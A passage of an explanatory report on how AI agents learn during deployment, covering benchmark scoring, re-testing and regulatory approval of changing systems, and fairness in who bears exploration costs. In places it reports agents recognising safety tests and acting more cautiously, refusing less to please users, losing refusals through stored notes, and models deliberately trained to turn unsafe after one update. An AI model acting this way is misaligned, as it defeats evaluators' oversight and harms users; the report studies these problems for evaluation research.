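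Taking the better of two games favours erratic agents. An agent that always completes 10 objectives scores 10, while one that completes 5 or 15 with equal probability scores 12.5 on average. Epoch's learning score removes some of this advantage by subtracting the result of a separate two-game run, in which both games are scored, from the result of the ten-game run. The agent can still take notes during and between the two games, so the short run is not a stateless baseline.

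At first, practice made no visible difference to agents' scores, which stayed flat over as many as 30 games in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, published in July 2026. Mistakes in the practice games carried no penalty, but the agents tried few strategies, which limits how much practice can help. Players build a deck of cards before each game, and the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst. Of 32 broad types of deck, each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes ended its last practice games as quickly as it could, to get to the ones that counted.

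This changed within months. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives with ten games than with two in one setting, and other frontier models were completing two or three more. Epoch attributes these gains to better notes. GPT-6 Astra did well partly because it worked out how to exploit a single card that bypasses much of the game, as the best human player had. Epoch then banned the card to test broader learning rather than the ability to find one trick. It still calls the trick legitimate, and one of the main reasons to explore is to find tricks like it.

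ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) forgives errors in another way. Agents work for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in areas such as science, software and office work. They may submit their work repeatedly and get feedback each time, and the score at any moment is the best result so far. It can never fall, even if the agent spoils its work an hour later. Averaged over all the tasks, it follows the curve

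S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

where t is the time spent, S_max is the level the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half that level, and β sets how steep it is. The fit is very close on average (R² = 0.998), although single tasks show long plateaus and sudden jumps.

A rising best score is weak evidence of learning, because more tries also mean more chances of a lucky result. ByteDance's researchers therefore tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks, using the same 12 hours either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points, while the best of the six shorter runs averaged 36.1. The 6.9-point difference is a fairer estimate of what experience added than the whole rise in the score.

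The comparison between models used 18 tasks on which their first attempts scored about the same, close to 7 out of 100, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. This learning speed rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. A trend line through the leading models shows it doubling roughly every three months, though it can't double many more times because the score stops at 100. Newer models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so they were learning more from each try and not just trying more often.

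Even so, most attempts fail. In a task about reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal, an agent using GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions, and only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The other 197 only took up time, but if each submission were a refund decision, each of those failures would have affected a customer.

### Paying for every move

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) goes the other way and charges for exploration. Agents play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so they have to find out what the controls do and even what counts as winning. The score on each level they complete is

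(human baseline actions ÷ agent's actions)²

where the baseline is the number of actions a fairly typical first-time player needed. Beating that player earns a small bonus. An agent that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. In practice the foundation stops a run at five times the human number, where the score is already down to 4%. Moves made to learn the rules count exactly like moves made to win. Thinking between moves is free, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, so an agent can raise its score by reasoning for longer before it tries anything.

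ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives level 5 five times the weight of level 1, which reduces the penalty for early errors. An agent that takes three times as many actions as the human on the first two of five levels, and matches the human on the rest, scores 82%. If it has the same trouble on the last two levels instead, it scores 47%. An agent that learns the game slowly but thoroughly therefore still scores well.

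When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no frontier model reached 1%. The Decoder reported later records of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and then 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its reasoning between moves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. So what looked like a basic inability to learn new games largely disappeared within the year, and part of the remaining gap came from how the software stored the model's experience.

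The foundation considered counting risk separately, since a player can lose a life or progress on a single move, but treated it as part of the action count because fewer moves mean less exposure to danger. That is reasonable in a puzzle game, but at a refund desk, looking up a customer's earlier refunds and paying out $500 would each count as one action, and the agent could improve its score by skipping the lookup.

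### Testing between lessons

An operator can also pause the agent periodically and test it on separate tasks. The results depend on how the tasks relate to one another. *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared sequences in which later tasks deliberately reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures with ordinary sequences that don't guarantee such reuse. The sequences built for reuse separated good memory designs from bad ones more clearly than the ordinary sequences, which barely separated them. On ordinary sequences and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made performance worse. A shop whose claims have little in common should therefore expect less from an agent's memory than a benchmark built for reuse would suggest.

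In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of adapting an agent based on Gemini 3.6 Flash. ReasoningBank stores lessons and retrieves the one from the most similar task. GEPA rewrites a section of the instructions that the agent reads on every task. Meta-Harness edits the instructions, memory files and control code, and keeps an edit only if it improves results on the current kind of task. The agents worked through two to four kinds of task in blocks of 50. After each block, the researchers froze the agent and tested it on new examples of every kind, including kinds it had not yet seen.

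Terminal advantage is the agent's accuracy at the end minus its accuracy before any learning, averaged over the kinds of task. Average advantage is the same difference measured at every checkpoint and averaged over the checkpoints as well. The table gives the means over four sequences, in percentage points. Plasticity here is the improvement in accuracy on each kind of task right after its own block, and stability is the drop in accuracy on that kind while the agent was learning the others.

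| | Terminal advantage | Average advantage | Plasticity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 | −1.9 |
| GEPA | 3.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | −4.3 |
| Meta-Harness | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −2.1 |

GEPA learned the most, but it also lost the most because a rule it wrote for one kind of task applied to all of them. Terminal and average advantage can rank methods differently. On a sequence of science experiments, tool use and database queries, GEPA had the higher terminal advantage (6.2 points against 1.6), but Meta-Harness had the higher average advantage (3.8 against 3.0). GEPA is the better choice there for someone who will use only the finished agent, while someone who needs all three kinds of work done throughout has a reason to prefer Meta-Harness.

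A terminal score can also miss a skill that the agent learned and then lost. In one sequence, the agent first had to ask users for missing details, and then met similar requests that were already complete, where needless questions counted against it. After the first block, GEPA's agent asked for missing details in 29.8% of the test runs that called for it, and its accuracy on these tasks was 15.5 points above its starting level. After the second block, it asked in only 11.2%, and its advantage had shrunk to 2.5 points. ReasoningBank's advantage on the same tasks fell from 12.5 to 4.5 points, because the requests were worded so similarly that it retrieved a lesson from the wrong kind of task about half the time. Mixing the tasks did not solve the problem, as GEPA's terminal advantage was only 0.9 points when its agent met four kinds of task in mixed order, compared with 5.8 points when it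 met them in blocks.

Average advantage leaves out the mistakes an agent makes on the tasks it learns from. Suppose the shop tests agent A after claims 50 and 100. A scores 95% both times, 75 points above its starting level, so its average advantage is 75 points. The 40 claims it got wrong before the first checkpoint are not included in that figure.

### Which failures do the damage

Most of these scores, like regret counted in satisfied customers, don't reflect how much harm each failure does. Suppose agent A fails by handing staff claims it could have settled itself, which costs $5 each time, while agent B fails by sending $80 to the wrong person. Over the first 100 claims, A's 42.5 failures cost $212.50 and B's 20 cost $1,600.

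Some benchmarks weigh errors by size. CL-Bench's poker players lose chips, and its forecasters lose more for larger errors. But on the database task, a wrong answer earns zero, the same as a right answer that took all 15 queries. An agent that normally answers correctly after five queries would score higher by skipping the fifth query, unless this made more than one in eleven of its answers wrong. Saving a query may be worth that many errors when the answer is a product statistic, but not when it is a check that stops the shop from paying the same customer twice.

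Few errors in these tests have lasting effects, either. Each poker hand starts with the same number of chips, each bug comes with a clean copy of the code, and each board game starts fresh regardless of how the last one went. These resets keep the comparison fair, but they remove the cases in which one bad action spoils many later ones. A score that treated a reversed payment and an unrecoverable one alike would also miss most of what safety tests look for.

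The scores also don't show whom a failure harms, because no customer depends on the answer to a benchmark's database question. Two agents could get the same score by failing on 20 claims out of 100, even if one failed at random and the other failed on every claim written in Polish. To see the difference, the shop would have to log how much each failure cost, whether anyone reversed it, and whom it affected. It would also have to check a sample of the claims nobody complained about, because otherwise it would count customers who gave up as satisfied.

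## Testing and approving an agent that keeps changing

A release test measures an agent as it was on the day of the test. If the refund agent passes in December and then learns from 10,000 claims, customers in March are dealing with a different agent. The December result still applies only to tested behaviour that the learning hasn't changed.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to explain the problem. Developers normally train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and release it, so users get the same model evaluators tested. That is no longer true if the model updates its weights while serving users. CodeBot could pick up hacking techniques from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. It could also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions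 typical of a safety test and behave more cautiously when it sees them.

A third danger is that CodeBot gradually refuses less, because most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose. Suppose 98 out of every 100 do, and the other two want malware. If CodeBot gives in and learns from user satisfaction, all 100 are satisfied, and the feedback supports giving in however much damage the malware does.

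### How frozen are today's agents?

The argument assumes that current models learn nothing from users between releases. This is still mostly true of the weights, but releases can be very close together. Cursor trains, tests and releases its Composer model in the usual order, yet a version may last only about five hours. If an outside institute took two weeks to test one version, Cursor could have released about 67 more by the time the institute reported its results.

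The Oxford post treats memory as a smaller problem, because an operator can delete a harmful document but nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That is a fair point about repair, but a test result can stop being valid even when the weights are frozen. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues studied became much less likely to refuse requests for malicious code once it had written down its own strategies, though its weights did not change. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, counts learning within a session and learning through stored memory as forms of continual learning, and both are already in wide use. So although the Oxford post puts continual learning at scale some way off for frontier models, release tests are already losing their validity for agents with memory.

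The post also assumes that nothing protects a model's safety training when the model learns something else. The experiments with harmless fine-tuning support this, although in one of them, replaying a few hundred old examples preserved most refusals.

If evaluators test a changing model continuously, it could learn from the tests and get better at passing them without getting safer, according to the post. They can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off, but the resources needed for so many tests are harder to avoid.

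### Same answers, different reactions to training

Even a model that passes a perfect test may give harmful answers after its next update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for black-box tests, in which the tester sees a model's answers but not its weights. In the paper, a model is aligned if it gives none of the answers on a forbidden list, such as bomb-making instructions. It is robust to an update if it still gives none after one training step of any size on a given dataset. The paper proves that for any such list and any dataset, however harmless, an aligned model may not be robust, and that no black-box test can certify that it is, even with unlimited questions.

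The reason is that models with different weights can give identical answers but react differently to training. Take a toy model with two weights that refunds w₁ × w₂ dollars for every dollar claimed. Model A has the weights 1 and 1, and model B has 10 and 0.1. Both refund exactly what the customer claims, so no test claim can tell them apart. Both then train for one step on the same correct example, a $100 claim for which the right refund was $110 because of postage. (The loss is half the squared error, with amounts in hundreds of dollars and a step size of 0.1.)

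| | Weights before | Refund on $100 before | Weights after | Refund on $100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 and 1 | $100 | 1.01 and 1.01 | $102.01 |
| Model B | 10 and 0.1 | $100 | 10.001 and 0.2 | $200.02 |

The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so B's small weight moves ten times as far as either of A's weights. B's large weight then multiplies that change by another ten.

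The proof does the same to the last layer of a neural network, with matrices in place of the two numbers. If the network has enough spare neurons, someone can choose the matrices so that a given update produces a given forbidden answer. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers hidden this way can grow without limit, in proportion to the number of spare parameters.

The theorems assume that some network passes the test, that a simple type of network can reproduce its behaviour, and that a few mild technical conditions hold. They show that fragile models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

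Bakman and colleagues also deliberately trained language models to be fragile. The training rewarded good behaviour from the current weights and bad behaviour from the weights that one training step on 32 ordinary instructions would produce. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B, in percent. Safe responses are to a standard set of harmful requests, and the trivia column is for a model trained to start giving false answers after the update.

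| | Original model: safe responses | Fragile model: safe responses | Fragile model: trivia answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 97.5 | 95.4 | 54.9 |
| After a step on the same 32 instructions | 97.3 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| After a step on others from the same collection | 97.3 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| After a step on a different collection | 98.7 | 22.3 | 52.6 |
| After a step on school maths | 97.5 | 92.3 | 54.9 |

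In a third version of the experiment, a model that had revealed none of a set of private facts revealed all of them after the step. A trial update can miss such faults. As the maths row shows, a tester who happened to choose maths problems for the trial would have passed the fragile model.

The fault also depended on step size, and with steps a tenth as large, the training failed to produce a model that passed the tests and then misbehaved. The fragile models' answers also did not exactly match the originals', so a broad enough test could in principle have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues reply that whoever builds such a model can add any known test to its training data.

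They do not claim that faults this extreme arise by accident. Milder faults do arise by accident, as in Cao and colleagues' experiments with harmless data, though those experiments used ordinary training runs rather than a single step.

The theorem does not rule out examining the model's internals or testing it again after the update, though a new test covers only the new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests finding the internal features that produce refusals, perhaps 50 of them, and checking after every batch of updates that they still work. This could take less work than trying thousands of prompts, and might give a warning before behaviour changes. The tools for following such features through training do not exist yet, but Cao and colleagues found that weakened refusals went with a measurable change inside the model, which gives some reason to think the approach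 could work.

### Testing the path instead of the starting point

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating the whole course of an agent's development. They define an agent's state as everything it carries forward, including its context, memories and weights. Since a state is far too large to compare between agents, they summarise it as a behavioural profile, written b(s,t) for the agent after turn t of session s. The profile covers what the agent can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities), such as refusing or being honest. Copies that start with the same profile develop different ones as they interact with different users.

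A change in one propensity can affect another that seems unrelated. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that mentioned goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. Monitoring software can go out of date too. If developers set it up using the released version of the agent, it may raise false alarms about things the agent has since learned to do properly, and miss new kinds of failure.

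The profile leaves out the agent's stored facts, tools and permissions. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that these affect behaviour in particular situations, but say they do not reduce to general traits. This is a large gap for a refund desk. An agent whose skills and habits haven't changed can still pay the wrong amount because of one false note about December orders, or do more damage because somebody gave it access to bank transfers.

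Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the agent through long simulated histories in a sandbox. They could write the histories themselves, simulate customers who react to what the agent does, or let the agent choose its next step. At regular intervals they would switch off learning and measure the profile. The results would show how often ordinary use produces a bad profile, and how much effort an attacker would need to produce one.

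Whether a sandbox test catches a failure can depend on the length of the histories. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent collapsed at round 60, so it would have passed a test that stopped after 50 rounds.

Pacchiardi and colleagues don't estimate how much work this would take, but it could be a lot. Suppose a supplier simulates 200 histories, stops each one 20 times and sets 500 test tasks at every stop. That is two million test tasks, in addition to the simulated claims. If one real history in 500 turns the agent bad, there is a 67% chance that none of the 200 simulated ones does. The supplier would probably have to repeat the exercise for each new base model or memory system.

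After release, a monitor trained on the sandbox histories would forecast each agent's profile from its current state and expected interactions, so that an operator could step in before the agent did harm. Pacchiardi and colleagues report no forecasting results of their own, but they cite a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up in its context. This is some evidence that forecasts can work within a single session, but not that they can work over months of stored lessons or repeated training.

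The effects of weight updates may be especially hard to forecast, because Cao and colleagues sometimes got very different results when they repeated the same training with another random seed. A forecast based only on the original model and the training data would have been the same for every repeat.

There may also be deeper limits on how well tests can predict an agent's behaviour. As with the weather, tiny differences between two agents could grow until they behave completely differently. An agent could also have several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which never appear in sandbox runs. One pair of diverging runs is enough to demonstrate the first problem, but no number of runs without problems can rule out either. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to build agents that are easier to predict. For example, an agent might stop learning after a set amount of experience,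 or pause when forecasts become unreliable.

Even a fairly accurate forecast would leave an operator with many agents to check. Suppose 1% of 10,000 agents will turn bad, and the monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. It raises 585 alarms, of which 90 are correct. Investigating 585 agents is much less work than investigating 10,000, but automatically resetting all 585 would erase sound lessons at 495 shops.

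### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have already had to decide how to handle software that changes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Manufacturers generally need a new submission for significant changes. Since 2022, the law has also let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, so the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

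The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe each intended change, the methods for developing and testing it, and its benefits and risks. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to make detection faster, provided the system's sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it leaves unmarked) stay above set levels. A version that processes images 20% faster and is otherwise equivalent can go straight into use. Using the system with a different dose of the imaging drug requires a new submission, because the plan does not include that change.

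The manufacturer should compare every changed version with the original device, especially if the agent changes often. If each update is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last version, ten updates can make the agent ten points worse. Applying the same allowance against the original limits the total loss to one point.

The guidance does not exclude devices that learn continuously. A plan may include automatic updates and let devices at different sites change in different ways. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that the plan should also specify how often updates may happen. But the FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, with clear limits on automatic ones. A system that adjusts one threshold within a fixed range could meet this description, but an agent that writes its own lessons could not, because nobody knows in advance what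 the lessons will be.

An FDA official quoted by Healthcare Dive said the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI devices by late 2024. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted about 1,450 authorised AI devices, and apparently none of them used generative AI. The scheme therefore has no track record yet with anything like a language model agent.

Few manufacturers of simpler devices use the plans either. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a plan. Use may be growing, since Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) found references to plans in 12 of that quarter's 86 authorisations, but the two counts may not have used the same criteria.

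### The EU's rules on systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act covers many more products, but its detailed requirements apply mainly to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Those requirements normally wouldn't apply to a refund agent.

The Act's definition of an AI system, as adopted in 2024, recognises that some systems adapt after deployment. Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A lending system could create such a loop if it rejected most applicants from one district and then learned only from the loans it had granted, because it would have no data on which rejected applicants would have repaid.

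Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance do not count, but the technical documentation must describe them in detail and explain how the system will stay compliant. A lending system could retrain every month within documented limits without a new assessment, but it would need one if it began to assess prospective tenants instead.

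The approach closely resembles the FDA's plans and has much the same main difficulty. A provider can easily document that a credit score may shift by a certain amount, but not everything an agent might infer from a year of conversations. Technical standards could clarify how much detail is enough. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

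The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, including the rule on feedback loops, partly because the standards were late. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If one unit was on the market in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. This exemption is hard to apply to agents that learn. A learning agent could lose it within days if new weights or new lessons count as a design change, but could change almost completely and keep it if only the learning method counts. A provider that wants to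 stay exempt also has a reason to delay design improvements, including ones that would make the agent safer.

The European Union also dropped its plan for a compulsory template for monitoring AI systems after release. Providers will still have to monitor them, and the European Commission is to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

### Re-test, approve in advance, or roll back?

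Re-testing every update gives the most direct evidence, because the tests run on the version that users will get. It works well when all users share the same weights, since one round of tests covers everyone. When each agent has its own memory, each one has to be tested separately. If 10,000 shops each have an agent that writes new notes every day, and each update is tested on 500 tasks, the supplier has to run five million tasks a day. Some memory systems test each lesson before storing it, which takes fewer tasks but misses problems caused by a combination of lessons.

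Frequent testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. Suppose an agent must get at least 190 out of 200 test claims right, and an update has lowered its true accuracy to 93%. The updated agent has a 16.6% chance of passing. If the developer makes small changes that leave the accuracy at 93% and tests each version on fresh claims, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is about 60%. A developer that releases several versions a day therefore needs either larger tests than one that releases two a year or a rule that counts failed attempts.

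Advance approval saves the regulator from reviewing every update, but the developer still has to test each one against the plan. Because each new version is tested, nobody has to predict its behavior from the old one, so the theorem on black-box tests is not an obstacle. The weakness of advance approval is that somebody must foresee the useful changes and choose the right measures. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o would have met any plan based on the tests the company was using at the time, because none of them measured sycophancy.

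Monitoring can catch faults that nobody foresaw, but only after they have affected someone. Suppose an update makes the refund agent pay the wrong person in one of every 1,000 cases, the supplier's agents handle 2,000 refunds a day, and complaints take two weeks to arrive. About 28 wrong payments will have gone out before the first complaint. Rolling back the update then stops further errors of this kind, but it doesn't recover the money, and it may also erase what the agents correctly learned during those two weeks.

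At the refund desk, the supplier could re-test the shared weights before every release and let each shop's agent learn on its own within an approved range. For instance, the agent might learn any return window from 30 to 93 days, while ordinary software stops it from raising its own payment limit. The agent can still learn something wrong within that range and refuse a valid return, so staff would also need to review a sample of refusals every week.

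## Who bears the cost of early mistakes

Even an agent that learns only within an approved range makes mistakes at first. These mistakes mostly harm people who won't benefit from what the agent learns, and nobody asked those people to help it learn. For example, the first customer whose December return the refund agent wrongly refuses has to complain before later customers can get their refunds without an argument.

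*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) treats exploration as an externality, a side effect that one party has on another. An algorithm's only reason to pass over the option that currently looks best is to benefit future users, so exploration is a burden they place on the current user. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) lists exploration among the harms from systems that constantly optimise. It adds that the companies running these systems may have little incentive to fix these harms, because they benefit from the experiments while users carry the risk.

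### When other people's data helps or hurts

Data generated by some users can leave others worse off. Raghavan and colleagues give an example in which a navigation app has to learn which of two bridges is faster. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority can reach only the bottom one, and one driver in 400 can use either.

The app uses a version of UCB, so when two options look similar, it tends to pick the less-tested one. With everyone on the app, it has far more data about the top bridge, so it tends to send drivers who have a choice over the bottom one. If only the minority used the app, it would have more data about the bottom bridge and would send the drivers who have a choice over the top one. So the majority's presence hurts these drivers if the top bridge is faster and helps them if it is slower. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm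 can match the better of the two outcomes in every case, because the bridges are too similar to tell apart.

That similarity also keeps the harm small. With a million drivers, the bridges in the example differ by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even if all 2,500 drivers with a choice took the wrong bridge, their combined loss would be 2.5. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, reply that if the difference between the bridges stays fixed as the number of drivers grows, the harm becomes negligible in the long run.

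Sometimes the app can learn without giving anyone a worse-looking route. Suppose a route's value depends on its length, tolls and traffic lights, and each feature has the same effect on every route. Drivers start from many different places, so the best-looking routes differ widely. By recommending them, the app learns how much each feature matters, so it also learns about routes it has never recommended. Raghavan and colleagues prove that with enough random variation of this kind, an algorithm that always takes the best-looking option has nearly the lowest average regret possible. The harm that the majority causes the minority also essentially disappears.

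The result depends on options sharing features whose effects add up in a simple way. Two refund procedures with nothing in common don't meet this condition, so an agent still has to explore them.

### Two groups and one bad option

Baek and Farias ask how the regret from exploration is divided between groups. They measure each group's regret only on its own members' tasks, against the best option available to that group. Their simplest case has two equally large groups and three options. Both groups can use the first option, only group A can use the second, and only group B can use the third.

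Suppose these options are worth 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the agent already knows the last two values. It still has to test the first option enough to rule it out. Each test loses 0.1 if the user is from group A and 0.4 if the user is from group B. If 100 tests are necessary, the total loss is 10 if all the tests are on group A users, and 5 + 20 = 25 if they are split evenly between the groups.

The two groups also need different amounts of evidence. If payoffs vary around their averages in a bell curve, the number of tests needed falls with the square of the gap. Group B's gap is four times as large, so on its own it would need a sixteenth as many tests, or 6.25. The table compares several ways of dividing the work.

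| | Tests by A | Tests by B | A's loss | B's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 100 | 6.25 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| A does all the tests | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Nash bargaining | 96.9 | 3.1 | 9.7 | 1.25 | 10.9 |
| Smallest loss for the worse-off group | 80 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

An algorithm that minimises total regret ends up in the second row, even if nobody intended it to treat the groups differently. Under KL-UCB, the first option's score rises slowly while the option goes untried. Once the score passes 0.6, the next user from group A tests the option, which pushes the score back down. The score therefore almost never reaches 0.9, where a user from group B would test the option.

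Baek and Farias prove that this pattern is general. Under any algorithm with the lowest possible total regret, the group with the least valuable best option does no better by sharing data than by learning alone. The group with the most valuable best option loses nothing from testing the options it shares with other groups. Both results hold in the limit of very many tasks and ignore losses that grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of tasks. In a simulation with options worth 0, 0.5 and 0.7, the pattern appeared quickly, and group B had almost stopped testing the shared option after about 200 of 3,000 rounds.

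Not every case involves a conflict. If the shared option were the best one for group A, members of group A would use it anyway, and group B would learn about it without either group giving anything up.

### Does efficiency justify it?

The case for letting group A do all the tests is fairly strong at first sight. Group A loses 10, the same as it would alone, and group B loses 2.5 less than it would alone. Moving one test from A to B reduces group A's loss by 0.1 but increases group B's by 0.4. The even split is clearly bad for group B, which loses eight times as much as it would by learning alone.

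But this total gives a loss the same weight whichever group bears it. If group A is poorer and each point matters five times as much to its members, a test by A counts as a loss of 0.5 and a test by B as 0.4. The total is then lowest when group B does all the testing. We can't tell from the arithmetic alone which weighting is right.

If money can make up for the losses, a better arrangement is for group A to do all the tests and be paid half of the 2.5 that group B saves. Group A's loss is then 8.75 and group B's is 1.25, so group A does better than under Nash bargaining and group B does equally well. It makes sense to choose who does the tests on grounds of efficiency, but that is a poor reason to leave them to bear the loss. Where money can't make up for the loss, as with a serious bleed in a drug trial, the tests themselves have to be divided fairly.

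Both groups' learning losses may also be small compared with the existing inequality between them. Group A has no access to the option worth 0.9, so it gets 0.3 less on every task, or 300 less over a thousand tasks. Baek and Farias exclude this gap from their measure because it would remain even if the agent knew everything.

### Dividing the tests by bargaining

Their remedy comes from the mathematician John Nash, who in 1950 asked how people should divide the gains from an agreement. Here, each group's gain is its regret when learning alone minus its regret when sharing data. The Nash solution maximises

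the sum, over all groups, of log(gain),

which is the same as maximising the product of the gains. If one group gains nothing, the product is zero, however much the others gain.

Nash showed that only this solution has all four of these properties. No other feasible agreement is better for one party without being worse for another. Parties in identical positions get equal gains. Removing agreements that nobody would have chosen doesn't change the result. The result also doesn't depend on the units in which each party measures its gains, so it stays the same if group A's losses count five times as much.

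In the example, if group B does x tests, group A gains 0.1x and group B gains 2.5 − 0.4x. The product of these gains is largest at x = 3.125. Group A's loss falls by only about 0.3 there, because group B would be better off learning alone if it did more than 6.25 tests.

Baek and Farias built an algorithm, PF-UCB, that reaches this division without knowing the payoffs in advance. It repeatedly estimates each group's fair share of the tests. When a user arrives, the algorithm tests an option that KL-UCB would choose for some group, if the user's group has done less than its share of that option's tests. Otherwise it gives the user the option with the highest average payoff so far.

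Fairness raises total regret above the minimum. In the example, the arrangement with the lowest total regret reduces it by 2.5 compared with separate learning, while the Nash solution reduces it by about 1.56, so fairness gives up 37.5% of the possible reduction. Baek and Farias prove that this share is never more than half if each option is open either to all groups or to only one. In 500 random cases, the median share was 7.3% with three groups and 1.5% with fifty. It rose to between 33% and 52% in cases with a deliberately lopsided structure.

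*Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) uses a different definition of fairness and minimises the regret of the worst-off group. In the example, this means that each group loses 8. Group B would lose only 2.5 on its own, so it has a strong reason to leave.

Fairness between individuals matters too, especially between early and late users. *Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits* (2023) treats each round as a different person and judges an algorithm by the geometric mean of their expected rewards. If two customers each have a 70% chance of being satisfied, the score is 70%. If one has a 90% chance and the other 50%, the ordinary average is the same but the score is only 67%, and if either has no chance, the score is zero. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that any policy that severely disadvantages one person therefore has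 a large Nash regret. The measure still allows some exploration, but it penalises an agent that learns by giving a few early users terrible service.

### Warfarin doses

Baek and Farias also applied their method to warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong one can cause serious harm. They used records of about 5,700 patients from nine countries whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. The simulated learner chose a low, medium or high dose based on a few features such as age, weight and two genes.

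The table shows regret for three racial groups, labeled A, B and C in the study. These are unrelated to the groups in the earlier example. Regret is given as a multiple of the logarithm of the number of patients, so the numbers are useful only for comparison.

| | Race A | Race B | Race C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Lowest total regret | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
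| Nash bargaining | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |

Sharing data more than halves total regret, but the method with the lowest total leaves group C with 90% of what remains. Compared with that method, Nash bargaining more than triples group C's gain from sharing, from 7.6 to 24.6, and raises total regret by only 1%. Most of the regret that group C avoids shifts to group B, whose regret rises more than fourfold but is still far lower than it would be without sharing.

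When Baek and Farias grouped the patients by age instead, the change was smaller. Under Nash bargaining, regret for patients under 70 fell from 151.6 to 149.3, and regret for older patients rose from 23.2 to 29.3. Total regret increased by about 2%.

No patient received a dose from either method. Baek and Farias fitted a simple model to the records, assumed it was correct and calculated the regret in the limit of very many patients. The study therefore shows that dividing regret more fairly can add little to the total with realistic data, but it does not show what would happen in a hospital.

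### Learning separately or sharing lessons

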